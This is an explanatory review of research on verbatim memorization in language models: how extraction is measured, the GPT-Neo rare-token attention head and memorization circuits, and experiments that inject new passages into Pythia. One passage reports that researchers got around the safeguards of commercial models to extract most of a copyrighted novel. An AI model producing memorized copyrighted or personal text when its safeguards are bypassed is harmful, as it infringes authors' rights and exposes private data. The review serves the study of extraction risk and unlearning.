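# Verbatim memorization in language models: dedicated components or general machinery

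## What verbatim memorization is and what the two views predict

Verbatim memorization is a language model's ability to reproduce a stretch of its training text exactly. For example, when a user types the first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* up to "perfectly normal", the model completes it with "thank you very much". According to the Stanford AI Lab, most models with around seven billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, adjusted during training) can do this. Some larger models can continue for the length of a book.

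A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It reads the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every possible next one. The software then picks a token, appends it and repeats the step. The model has no copy of its training text to consult, so whatever lets it reproduce a passage must be in its weights. Some researchers think this recall depends on a few identifiable parts of the network. Others think it uses the same machinery as ordinary language modelling and that nobody can remove it cleanly.

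### Defining and counting memorized text

The usual test measures only behaviour. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) call a string extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contain a k-token text (the prefix) followed directly by the string (the continuation), and the model produces the string when given the prefix under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model outputs the number when given the first four words, the number is extractable. A passage is 32-extractable if a 32-token prefix yields the correct next 32 tokens. Many studies use a 50-token prefix and a 50-token continuation; 50 tokens are about 25 words in the data that Carlini and colleagues used.

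Language models reproduce more memorized text when given longer prefixes. In a sample that deliberately over-represented repeated text, a six-billion-parameter model completed 33% of passages from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450. The effect can be larger for a single work. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prefixes, and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. Failing to extract a passage is therefore weak evidence that the model has not memorized it.

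Shorter continuations also raise the count, because a good model can guess them without having memorized them. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training set and 5,000 from articles that postdate it. With 10-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, but the same test also flagged 1.84% of the unseen ones. About a quarter of the apparent memorization could therefore be ordinary prediction. With 50-token continuations, the figures fell to 0.74% and 0.04%.

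Even a 50-token match can occur without memorization when the text is predictable. GPT-2 models, trained on a different dataset, completed about 6% of the test passages that Carlini and colleagues used, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size, trained on the passages, completed 40%. A yes-or-no criterion also misses partial recall. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, instead measure the longest run of tokens that the model reproduces correctly. They prompt the model with every stretch of 8, 16, 32 and 64 tokens from a passage, leaving out prompts that already contain the start of the answer.

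The last choice is how exact the match must be. Greedy decoding yields one output per prefix, and a single changed comma makes it a failure. The alternative is to compute the probability that the model, choosing its tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, would produce the true continuation z:

p = P(z₁ | prefix) × P(z₂ | prefix, z₁) × … × P(z₅₀ | prefix, z₁ … z₄₉)

Because p is a product of fifty probabilities, it is tiny for most text. For p to reach 0.1%, the tokens must have a geometric mean probability of about 87%. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, used that threshold and found a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that Llama 1 13B would produce verbatim about one time in seven, although the greedy test misses it. On 10,000 Wikipedia passages, the extraction rate for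 OLMo 2 32B was 0.61% under greedy exact match and 1.62% when greedy outputs could differ by up to five token edits. The probability threshold gave 1.42% for exact text and at least 2.57% with the same five edits allowed, which is more than four times the greedy exact-match rate.

An intervention meant to remove a memorized passage can pass an exact-match test by changing only one word of the output. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) makes the same point about defences that block only exact copies.

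### Why it matters

Memorization varies widely between works, even when the average rate is low. Llama 3.1 70B memorized roughly 0.6% of passages sampled from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, yet Cooper and colleagues, in their 2025 book study, obtained a near-exact copy of the first *Harry Potter* novel from its opening words. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models from 2025 on the same novel. They recovered 76.8% of it near-verbatim from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3. After getting around the safeguards of the other two, they recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. In most of their experiments on other books, they recovered 10% or less.

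If the weights contain a copy of a book, a court could treat the model itself as an infringing copy and order its destruction. US courts have so far resisted this argument, but a German court accepted that memorized text inside a model can infringe. That ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues wrote. Privacy law raises a similar problem. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) notes that Europeans have a legal right to have their personal data erased. If developers could remove one passage without changing the rest of the model, they would have a remedy short of retraining.

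### The parts of a transformer

The models in question are transformers, which turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds its output to it. The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token. GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model that several of the experiments use, has 12 layers.

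Each layer contains attention heads, 12 of them in GPT-Neo 125M, which move information between positions. A head multiplies the vector at the current position by its query matrix, and the vectors at that position and all earlier ones by its key matrix. The better a query and a key match, the more weight the head gives to that position. The head then uses its value matrix to extract content from the positions it has weighted, and an output matrix to write the result into the current residual stream. In the notation of *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), slightly simplified, the head adds

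Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_V W_O

at position i, where xⱼ is the vector at position j and aᵢⱼ the attention weight. Queries and keys determine where the head reads. The value and output matrices determine what it carries over.

The other component of a layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately and, in most models, consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, from the current vector, then multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the stream. Because heads and neurons both add to the stream, *Weight Patching* (2026) treats them as comparable units, and a researcher can remove one while leaving the others in place. It is harder to tell what a neuron does, because a model represents far more concepts than it has neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes how each concept is therefore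 spread across many neurons, which gives some reason to doubt in advance that a handful of them would hold one passage and nothing else.

### Ways to find and remove a part

Localization means finding which heads, neurons or weights a behaviour depends on. The most direct method is ablation, which involves switching a part off, usually by setting it to zero, and seeing what changes. If recall stops, it depended on that part. However, zero can be an unusual value for a component, so some of the damage may come from later layers receiving input unlike any they received in training.

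Gradient attribution ranks a model's parts without removing any. It computes how much a small change in each weight would affect the loss, which measures the model's error in predicting the continuation. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) scored each matrix by the largest such effect among its weights. Because the ranking is based on small changes, a part can score highly even if the model doesn't need it.

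Activation patching tests whether a model's output depends on a particular internal state. The researcher runs the model on two texts and copies the state at one layer and position from one run into the other. If the model still produces the correct next token after a state from random text replaces one from the memorized prefix, that token did not depend on the original state.

Unlearning changes the weights of a trained model so that it no longer produces particular content. The simplest version adjusts the weights to raise the loss on that content, where training had lowered it. More careful versions also penalize any change in the model's predictions on other text.

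### The two views and four tests

The dedicated-components view holds that verbatim recall depends on identifiable parts of the network that do little else. This is intuitively plausible because no rule of grammar yields a phone number, so the digits must be somewhere in the weights, and weights that encode them have little obvious use for anything else. Stoehr and colleagues found experimental support in GPT-Neo 125M, where an early-layer attention head attends mainly to rare tokens and appears especially involved in recalling paragraphs. They also reported that memorization spreads over many layers and components, so their position is milder than the view others draw from their work.

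The shared-machinery view holds that recall relies mostly on the same parts of the model that do ordinary language modelling. Any competent model predicts "much" after "thank you very", whether or not the passage was in its training data. A model might therefore store a little about the less predictable words of a passage and use its general ability to predict the rest. Huang and colleagues argue for this view based on experiments in which they inserted new passages into the training data of Pythia, a family of open models. Defenders of the view can accept that a model stores something specific to a passage, since it cannot recite a random number that was not in its training data. They expect recall and general ability to be entangled, so that removing one harms the other.

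Four tests bear on the dispute. One of them uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better).

| Test | Dedicated-components view | Shared-machinery view |
|---|---|---|
| Does switching the part off stop recall? | Yes | Only in part, unless the part is large |
| Does it leave other text intact? | Yes; perplexity hardly rises | No; general ability falls along with recall |
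| Does it also stop passages not used to find the part? | Yes, if one mechanism serves all passages; no, if each has its own weights | Only where general ability suffers too |
| Does the passage stay gone under altered prompts? | Yes | No; other prompts can still lead to it |

Stopping recall by switching off part of a model supports the dedicated-components view only if the model can still write other text. Switching off a whole layer, for example, might stop recall but also leave the model unable to write a sentence. Both effects come in degrees, so the relevant measure is how much recall falls for a given rise in perplexity on other text.

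A researcher who searches millions of weights for those that affect fifty chosen passages will probably find some, even if the model has no general mechanism for recall. Testing on new passages guards against mistaking those weights for such a mechanism. Researchers can also alter the prompts to check whether the model has lost the text or only one way of reaching it. For example, they might start the prompt a few words later in the passage or replace a word with a near-synonym.

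The proposed locations for memorization differ. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) cites both the low-layer head in GPT-Neo and work in which switching off attention in the highest layers reduced memorization while preserving performance. These findings seem to conflict with the idea of a single site, though differences between models or between kinds of memorized passage could explain them.

### Being necessary for recall and storing the text

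A component can be necessary for recall without storing any of the passage. Suppose a training set repeats the line "Ana Ruiz: 555-6789" many times. At the colon, an attention head copies the name forward from the earlier positions, and neurons in a later MLP respond to that name by raising the score of "555". Ablating the head stops the model from producing the number, even though the number is stored in the MLP weights. The head copies names forward in all sorts of text, so the same ablation would also worsen the model's predictions on a news story about Ana Ruiz.

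*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) reports a division of this kind in small single-layer transformers. The researchers trained the models on 100,000 random strings of 100 bits, which a model can predict only by memorizing them. Models whose attention weights stayed at zero throughout training failed to learn the strings, so attention was necessary. To find where the strings were stored, the researchers trained models on one set and then on another, after which the models could no longer recall the first. Restoring the old MLP weights while keeping the newer attention weights raised accuracy on the first set above chance, which should not have happened if the strings had been stored mainly in the attention weights. General language skill doesn't help predict random bits, so the experiment is better evidence that the two roles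 can separate than that language models store prose in the same way.

Ablation can also miss parts that do store the text. If two groups of neurons each hold Ana Ruiz's number, the model can still produce it with either group switched off, so a study that ablates them one at a time will miss both. Ablation can show that a model needs a part to produce a passage, but showing that the part stores the passage takes something closer to the weight swap, where putting the part into a model that has lost the passage restores it.

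## An attention head linked to memorized paragraphs in GPT-Neo

The claim that verbatim recall depends on a particular attention head goes back to Stoehr and colleagues. They studied GPT-Neo 125M, the smallest model of its family, because it memorizes plenty of text and is small enough to examine matrix by matrix. One head in the second layer stood out in more than one of their comparisons between memorized and non-memorized paragraphs. However, they never switched that head off, and heads that behave similarly appear in models that have little to do with recitation.

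### The paragraphs and the altered prompts

GPT-Neo's training data, the Pile, is a public collection of 825 gigabytes of English text and code. Stoehr and colleagues started from 100-token paragraphs that Carlini and colleagues had sampled from it. They removed paragraphs in which fewer than half of the tokens were distinct. They also removed paragraphs containing words such as "license" or "copyright", which were disproportionately common in the sample. This left 13,450 paragraphs, the most frequent of which occurs 40,382 times in the Pile.

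They then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each paragraph and counted how many of the next 50 it reproduced under greedy decoding before its first error. The memorized set is the 442 paragraphs for which it reproduced all 50, and the non-memorized set is the 12,422 for which it reproduced at most 10.

These two groups differ in more than memorization. The five memorized examples that the paper prints are two newsletter sign-up notices, a list of baseball trademarks and two fragments of web-page code, so some of the differences between the groups may come from comparing boilerplate with other text. The model also gives these passages lower probabilities than its perfect scores suggest. Its mean loss on the five examples ranges from 0.26 to 1.07 per token, which corresponds to a typical probability of 77% to 34% for each correct token. Even at 77%, random sampling would produce all 50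 tokens only two or three times in a million attempts, so none of the five would pass the 0.1% probability threshold described earlier.

The researchers replaced one prefix token at a time with a random one and decoded again to see which tokens mattered for recall. Sometimes changing a single early word altered much of the continuation. In one paragraph, replacing "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the prefix, reduced the match by 45 tokens. On average, though, the continuations of memorized paragraphs were harder to change than those of non-memorized ones. For non-memorized paragraphs, the researchers measured change against the model's own output from the unaltered prefix. They suggest that a non-memorized continuation is easier to change because it has many equally likely paraphrases, while a memorized one has few.

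A large drop in this score doesn't always mean that the model has lost the passage, because the count stops at the first error. One of the newsletter notices, from *The Nation*, should continue with "three actions in your inbox every week". After the researchers altered the prefix, the model wrote "03" instead of "three actions" and scored zero, even though it then reproduced the original wording for several more sentences. A perfect score can also include text the model didn't need to recall. In this notice, the phrase "three actions in your inbox every week" already appears in the prefix, so the model could have copied it.

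### Where the gradients are largest

Each layer of GPT-Neo 125M has 50 weight matrices, four for each of the 12 attention heads and two for the MLP. Stoehr and colleagues scored all 600 matrices in the model by gradient attribution, using the loss on the last 50 tokens of each paragraph. They averaged the scores separately over 50 memorized and 50 non-memorized paragraphs.

Memorized paragraphs had smaller gradients overall, which follows from the loss function. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the loss is −log p, and its derivative with respect to that token's score is p − 1. This derivative is −0.05 when p is 0.95 and −0.8 when p is 0.2. Backpropagation computes the gradients of all the weights from the derivatives with respect to the token scores, so text that the model predicts well produces small gradients for nearly all weights.

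A larger share of the gradient fell in the lower layers for memorized paragraphs, in both attention and MLP matrices, and in the higher layers for non-memorized ones. Across paragraphs with intermediate scores, the pattern shifted smoothly from one profile to the other. This is evidence against a separate mechanism that switches on only for fully memorized text, although averages over many paragraphs could hide a sharp change within each.

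Scoring each matrix by its single most sensitive weight also ranks a matrix with one very sensitive weight above one with thousands of moderately sensitive weights, even if the second contributes more to recall in total. The scores are therefore a way to choose candidates for further tests.

### Unlearning with 0.1% of the weights

Stoehr and colleagues ran one such test by fine-tuning the model to forget. They used a contrastive objective, which treats the two groups of paragraphs differently:

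C(θ) = −L(x_M; θ) + D_KL(x_N; θ, θ₀)

Here θ is the current weights, θ₀ is the original weights, x_M is a memorized paragraph, and x_N is a batch of non-memorized paragraphs. L is the loss on the memorized continuation. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's predictions on x_N differ from the original model's, and is zero when they match. Fine-tuning lowers C, which makes the memorized continuation less likely while limiting changes to the model's predictions on other text.

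The researchers computed the gradient of this objective over 50 memorized paragraphs, leaving out the embeddings (the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back) and some minor parameters. They then updated only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, for ten steps. For comparison, they also tried updating all the weights, or a random 0.1% of them.

Updating only the 0.1% of weights selected using gradients removed more of the memorized continuations than updating all the weights, and changed fewer of the non-memorized ones. Updating a random 0.1% did not remove the paragraphs. Small changes to the selected weights can therefore disrupt recall of these paragraphs, while equally sparse changes to random weights did not.

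The dedicated-components view requires that those weights do little else, which is less clear. The researchers chose the 0.1% before the first update and kept the same selection throughout. At that point θ equals θ₀, so D_KL is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero. The penalty for disturbing other text therefore had no effect until the updates began, and the selection reflected only how much each weight affected the memorized paragraphs.

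The optimizer may also explain part of the advantage over updating every weight. The researchers used Adam, which scales each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's own gradient, so weights with tiny gradients can move about as far as weights with large ones. Updating the whole network would therefore disturb tens of millions of weights that barely affect the memorized paragraphs, which could worsen its predictions on other text even if no part of the network specialized in recall.

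The paper reports no test on memorized paragraphs left out of the fine-tuning, so the selected weights may matter only for the 50 paragraphs used to find them. The researchers also did not check, as later work did, whether altered prompts could bring the text back. They concluded that it is difficult to remove memorized paragraphs while leaving the others unchanged.

They also tried to overwrite each memorized continuation with the alternative the model had produced after a change to the prefix, by replacing the first term of the objective with the ordinary loss on the alternative text. Updating the selected 0.1% of weights worked about as well as updating all of them, but in both cases overwriting was less successful than simple unlearning. Making a model stop producing a passage is evidently easier than making it produce a specific replacement, which suggests that successful unlearning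 needn't involve finding and rewriting a stored copy.

### Head 2 of layer 1

The value matrix of head 2 in layer 1 stood out most in the gradient maps. Numbering starts at zero, so this is the third head of the second layer. A value matrix determines what a head carries over from the positions it reads, so the researchers next examined which positions this head reads.

At the first token after the prefix of one memorized newsletter notice, head 2 attended to words such as "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email", while heads 3 to 11 of the same layer attended more to punctuation and common function words. The loss was also most sensitive to the values that head 2 computed at those distinctive words, including "email", whose replacement had disrupted the continuation most.

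To test the pattern more widely, Stoehr and colleagues ranked the tokens in each prefix from rarest to most frequent, using counts from their whole set of paragraphs, and added up the attention each head gave to each rank. Head 2's attention correlated with token frequency at −0.97, the strongest correlation of any head in the layer.

That correlation is based on totals over many paragraphs, so it doesn't measure how often the head picks out the rarest token in a given paragraph. Tokens with equal frequency share a rank, so many paragraphs have no tokens at the highest ranks, which could by itself lower the totals for frequent tokens. The contrast with the other heads is therefore better evidence than the size of the correlation.

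More importantly, the researchers computed the correlation over all the paragraphs in their set, more than 90% of which were not memorized. The head attends to rare tokens whether or not the model recites memorized text, so its attention pattern may be useful for recall but isn't specific to it.

The attention pattern might partly explain the head's high gradient score. The gradient of a value matrix sums contributions from every position the model predicts. These contributions are likely to reinforce one another if the head attends to the same few rare words from all 50 positions, and would add up to less if it attended to different, common words each time. Stoehr and colleagues did not separate this effect from a special role in memorization.

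They propose that the model looks up a paragraph in memory by its combination of unusual words, a "bag of its rare words". In the newsletter example, the head would gather information from "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email" and write the combination into the residual stream. Later layers would respond by raising the scores of the tokens that follow in that notice. Few other texts contain the same rare words, so a handful of them could identify the passage.

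This hypothesis fits the finding that one distinctive word can divert a whole continuation. It is also consistent with memorized paragraphs being robust on average, because a signature made of several words might survive the loss of one. But a bag of words has no order, so it could at most identify the passage. Other parts of the model would have to track the position in the passage and supply the right word at each step. The researchers did not test the hypothesis. One possible test would be to give the model the head's output from one memorized passage while it was reciting another.

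### The missing ablation

No experiment in the paper switches off head 2 alone and measures the effect on recall. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, has a copy of the README for the paper's code. It lists notebooks on changing tokens, activation patching, gradients, attention patterns and editing, but none on ablating a head.

The fine-tuning experiment can't replace this test because it was not confined to the head. The value matrix of one head in GPT-Neo 125M has 768 × 64 = 49,152 weights. The model has about 85 million weights outside its embeddings, so the 0.1% selected for fine-tuning is about 85,000 weights. Even if the selection included the entire value matrix, roughly 36,000 of the selected weights were outside it.

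The paper reports that activation patching, the closest it came to a causal test, pointed to different components than the gradients did. For 50 memorized paragraphs, the researchers patched activations between the original prefix and a version with one changed token. They patched at the changed position and measured the effect on the first output token that the change had altered. A related analysis of the same two positions found large gradients in the keys and queries of layer 2, one layer above the proposed memorization head. The paper's limitations section nevertheless says the different methods point to similar components, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

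Later papers have sometimes overstated this finding. For example, *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) says that Stoehr and colleagues removed memorization by fine-tuning a single attention head. The original paper found many components involved, and supports only the narrower claim that head 2 reads rare tokens and that recall of the tested paragraphs is sensitive to its value matrix. In their own experiments, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues switched off single heads in Pythia and found one with a large effect on recall in models of up to a billion parameters.

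### Small circuits in the same model

In a follow-up, *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025), Lasy, Knees and Woltran looked for the connections between components that matter for recall in GPT-Neo 125M. They started with 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the model completes perfectly from a 50-token prefix. They then shortened each prefix until the model diverged from the memorized text, to find the point where one more token determined whether it recited the passage or wrote something else.

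The researchers then searched for circuits, which are small sets of connections that account for most of a behaviour. One search concerned the start of recitation. The other compared two continuations of the same prefix, one ending in the next memorized token and one ending in the token the model preferred. To test a circuit, they replaced the signals along its connections with signals from a contrasting prompt. They accepted the smallest circuit that reproduced at least 85% of the effect of replacing the signals everywhere.

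The circuit for starting recitation had 141 connections, or 0.43% of the total, and the circuit for continuing it had 14. When Lasy and colleagues disrupted the 141-connection circuit in prompts that were already on the memorized path, the share of cases in which the model ranked the memorized token first fell from 97% to 13%. Disrupting every connection had almost the same effect. Disrupting the 141-connection circuit also reduced this share on text they had not used to find the circuit. It fell from 78% to 9% on GitHub code and from 91% to 5% on Common Crawl web pages. The 14-connection circuit worked much less well when applied to starting recitation.

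These numbers may be weaker evidence for dedicated components than they appear, because the contrasting prompts in the continuation test differ only in their last token. In one example, the memorized text reads "is a Polish weightlifter." and continues with "He". The contrasting prompt ends in "weightlifter who", and the model then predicts "competed". A model that receives the signals for "who" should stop predicting "He", whether or not it has memorized anything. The circuit may therefore carry information about the last token, which a model needs for any kind of prediction.

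The circuit for starting recitation worked much less well when the researchers filled the connections with zeros or average values instead of signals from the matched prompts. With the smaller circuit, the tracked token was the model's top prediction in at most 0.15% of cases, compared with 8.5% to 11.25% with the matched prompts. The aim was to lower that share to about 13%, so the fall to almost zero suggests that the replacement signals disrupted the model's predictions more generally. Lasy and colleagues concluded that the results depend heavily on their matched prompts, and they questioned whether such a small circuit could be the complete mechanism.

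They suggest that a small "trigger" circuit starts recitation, while the text itself is stored throughout the model. This would explain why they could disrupt recall so easily when Stoehr and colleagues had found memorized paragraphs hard to corrupt. It also fits the distinction between parts needed for recall and parts that store the text. The idea is still a hypothesis, because neither study located the stored text, whether by moving it from one model to another or by other means.

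### Rare-token heads in other models

Attention to rare tokens also occurs in models doing other work, so it is not by itself a sign of a memorization mechanism. Five years before the GPT-Neo study, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, found it in four models that translate from English into Russian, German or French. They examined the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. In each model, one head in the encoder's first layer contributed far more to the model's predictions than the other heads in that layer, and it attended mainly to the least frequent words.

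The pattern was clearest in a model trained on film subtitles. In sentences whose rarest token was outside the 500 most frequent, the head attended most to the rarest token 66% of the time, and to one of the two rarest 83% of the time. In models trained on a standard set of translated texts, the head attended most to one of the two rarest tokens in more than half of such sentences. When Voita and colleagues pruned the subtitle model's encoder from 48 heads to 17, a head with this function remained.

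A head that attends to rare words is useful for translation, and for predicting the next word in a newspaper article, because rare words usually carry more of a text's content than common ones. The two heads may have different roles, since a translation model's encoder can process the whole sentence at once, while GPT-Neo can use only the preceding tokens. Still, their similarity suggests that head 2 may help with text in general. If so, switching it off should also worsen the model's predictions on passages it hasn't memorized.

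Evidence from GPT-2, whose design is closer to GPT-Neo's, points the same way. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, split the attention scores of the first layer into separate terms. One of these depends only on the token that a head might attend to, regardless of the token doing the attending:

T = b · e / σ

Here e is the vector for the token, b is a fixed vector specific to the head, and σ is a scaling factor. A token with a large T attracts attention in any context. All three quantities come from the model's weights, so the researchers could calculate T without running the model on any text.

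In several heads, this built-in preference was stronger for rarer tokens. The rank correlation between T and token frequency was −0.68 for head 7 and −0.31 for head 1. Head 7 was also the best of the 12 at linking pieces of words and names that belong together, such as "sap" and "iens" in "sapiens". Kamoda and colleagues had set out to study this linking, which a model needs for almost any text.

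*Scan and Snap* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical reason to expect such heads. It analyzes a one-layer transformer learning to predict the next token, and separates distinctive tokens, which occur with only one possible next token, from common tokens such as "the", which occur with many. Attention starts out uniform, and the paper proves that training shifts it towards the distinctive tokens and away from the common ones. Common tokens give little help in choosing between possible next tokens, so ignoring them improves the model's predictions.

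The proof requires simplifying assumptions, including very long inputs and no information about word order. Among distinctive tokens, those that occur more often with the current token attract more attention, so distinctive tokens are not quite the same as rare ones. But the result shows that a preference for informative words can arise from ordinary next-token training, without the model memorizing whole passages.

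Huang and colleagues tested whether a model can memorize new text using its existing attention heads. They continued training a 160-million-parameter Pythia model with all its attention heads fixed, so that only the MLP weights could change. When a new sequence appeared once in every 10,000 training examples, the model learned to reproduce about 40 of its tokens on average, roughly 80% as many as a model in which all the weights could change. The model had therefore used heads trained for general language modelling to recall text that those heads had never been trained on. When the sequence appeared only once in every 50,000 examples, training the MLP weights alone was no longer enough.

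## Injecting new passages into Pythia and tracing how they are recalled

The experiment with fixed attention heads is part of a larger study by Huang and colleagues, which provides the main experimental evidence for the shared-machinery view. They concluded that verbatim memorization is so closely tied to general language ability that removing it without making the model worse will be very difficult.

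### One checkpoint, two models

Studying a finished model can show that it recites a passage, but not what it would have written if the passage had been missing from its training data. Wei and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell whether a model memorized a sentence because the sentence is simple or because it was repeated. Retraining the model without the sentence would answer the question, but would take a lot of compute.

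Huang and colleagues found a substitute that takes less compute. Pythia's developers published checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, along with the training data in its original order. The researchers took one checkpoint and continued its training twice. The control model received the next stretch of the original data, and the treatment model received the same stretch with new passages replacing some examples at regular intervals. Both models started from identical weights and trained on almost identical text, so the control is roughly what the treatment model would have been without the passages.

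Training also depends on the optimizer's running averages of past gradients. If the optimizer starts without them, the first few batches change the weights too much. So for the experiments with repeated passages, the researchers trained an earlier checkpoint on a million examples and used the optimizer state from the end of that run.

The researchers collected 100 passages of 256 tokens each from Wikipedia, BBC News, research papers, novels and code in three new programming languages. All the passages date from after 2020, when the Pile's coverage ends, and the researchers checked that none shared more than 50 characters in a row with the Pile. They also made a copy of each passage with the same tokens in random order, which leaves little structure that could help a model predict the next token.

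The experiments used different sizes of Pythia and different checkpoints:

| Experiment | Models | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Recall after one exposure | 2.8B and 6.9B, from step 80,000 | 16 passages and their shuffled copies |
| Effect of training stage, model size and shuffling | 160M and 2.8B, from steps 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 | Normal and shuffled, once every 50,000 or 10,000 examples |
| Dependence on the prefix | 160M, from step 80,000; finished 6.9B | 50 injected passages; 50 from the Pile |
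| Swaps between models | 160M, from step 80,000 | 120 memorized passages, once every 10,000 examples |

To fit most of these runs on a single processor, the researchers shortened the training examples from Pythia's usual 2,048 tokens to 256. They also reduced the batch size, the number of examples used for each weight update, from 1,024 to 128 for the 160M model and 40 for the 2.8B model.

### Recall after a single exposure

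Huang and colleagues sampled sequences from the Pile that Pythia 6.9B reproduces and estimated how often each one occurs there. About 94% occurred at least once per five million training examples, or roughly 20 times in the whole training set. The other 6% were rarer, and some occurred only once or twice, so the model seems at first sight able to memorize some text after seeing it once.

The researchers read these rare sequences and found other explanations for them. In 54% of cases the text followed a template, and the prompt usually supplied the parts that varied. Another 21% were variants of other text with different spacing, punctuation or wording, which an exact count misses. A further 17% continued a pattern such as a numbered list, and 8% combined frequent phrases. In one example, the model correctly expands the medical abbreviation "SGOT" and continues to the next entry in the list.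 The Stanford AI Lab notes that this sequence occurs once in the training data, but that a checkpoint saved before the model saw it already produced it.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, ran this check by retraining models from scratch. They first trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected the 50-token texts that each model could complete from the first 25 tokens. They then deleted those texts from the training data and trained new models, which still completed up to 40% of the deleted texts. The researchers searched the data for a random sample of these and found near-copies of every one. When they instead deleted any stretch that shared five consecutive tokens with a target text, only about 1% of the completions remained, and these were more often predictable patterns, such as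 counting in Roman numerals.

The fall from 40% to 1% suggests that most of the surviving completions came from similar text elsewhere in the data, which the model could have memorized, rather than from general skill with language. A passage that seems rare may therefore be a common one that exact matching has undercounted. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) replicated the basic effect with a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which completed 74.4% of the test sequences although its training data did not contain them verbatim.

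Huang and colleagues also tested single exposure directly by putting a new passage into the first batch of a training run and measuring recall every 10 steps for 200 steps. Recall peaked 25 to 100 steps after the exposure and was weaker with larger batches. With 128 examples per batch, the 6.9B model reproduced about 12 tokens of a normal passage at peak recall. It reproduced about 5 tokens of a shuffled passage, regardless of batch size. These figures are the best results over many prompts, so they may include tokens that the model could have predicted without having seen the passage.

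The conditions favoured memorization. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was about twice its value at that point in Pythia's original training. The passage, which the researchers cut to 224 tokens, also made up 1/128 of its batch. In one of Pythia's original batches of about 2.1 million tokens, it would have made up about 1/9,400 and influenced the update much less. The researchers concluded that models smaller than 6.9 billion parameters are extremely unlikely to memorize an arbitrary passage from one exposure.

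The effect of batch size may not carry over to passages that appear many times in training. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) compared one-billion-parameter models trained with the same compute. Larger batches increased verbatim recall, especially for sequences that appeared more than 32 times.

A single exposure can also leave traces that a recall test does not detect. Wei and colleagues pretrained models of one and eight billion parameters on data containing passages they had inserted a known number of times. In an 8B model, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered loss on it, but a difference in exact recall appeared only at 16 copies. A single copy raised accuracy on some benchmark questions. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* cites work in which small changes to a model's weights caused the model to produce complex sequences it had seen only once.

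These traces tend to fade. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that the probability a model assigns to a batch jumps right after training on it, but much of the gain is later lost. Huang and colleagues' result is therefore best read as a limit on what a model can recite after one exposure. The limit may be looser for larger models, since Wei and colleagues' 8B models needed fewer copies of a passage to memorize it than their 1B models did.

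### Better models memorize more

Pythia memorized longer stretches with repeated exposure, and models that were already better memorized more. Huang and colleagues injected passages once in every 50,000 examples, starting from an early, a middle and a late checkpoint. They measured recall after 40 occurrences in the 160M model and after 20 in the 2.8B model. Later checkpoints memorized longer stretches than earlier ones of the same size. Optimizer state and learning rate don't explain this difference, because the researchers used the same ones for each checkpoint of a given size. The 2.8B model memorized more than the 160M model from half as many exposures.

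They had expected this result because a better model already assigns higher probabilities to the words of a new passage and so has less to learn about it. Guessing can explain only part of the improvement. Later checkpoints may guess more of the words correctly, which would lengthen the matches without any change in memory, but they also memorized more of the shuffled passages, whose random order they could not guess.

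In most comparisons, the models memorized shuffled passages less well than normal ones. The exception was the 2.8B model at step 10,000. The gap narrowed when passages appeared once in every 10,000 examples, especially in the 160M model. Perplexity fell faster on the shuffled passages, but it also started much higher.

These results count against the idea that a model needs only a set of unusual words to look up a passage, as in the rare-token hypothesis for GPT-Neo. Shuffling keeps all the rare words and puts them in combinations that occur nowhere else. If a distinctive set of words were enough, shuffled text should be at least as easy to memorize as the original. However, unusual words might still make a passage easier to look up, even if shuffling makes its content harder to store. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiments, models memorized strings of rare tokens more easily than random ones.

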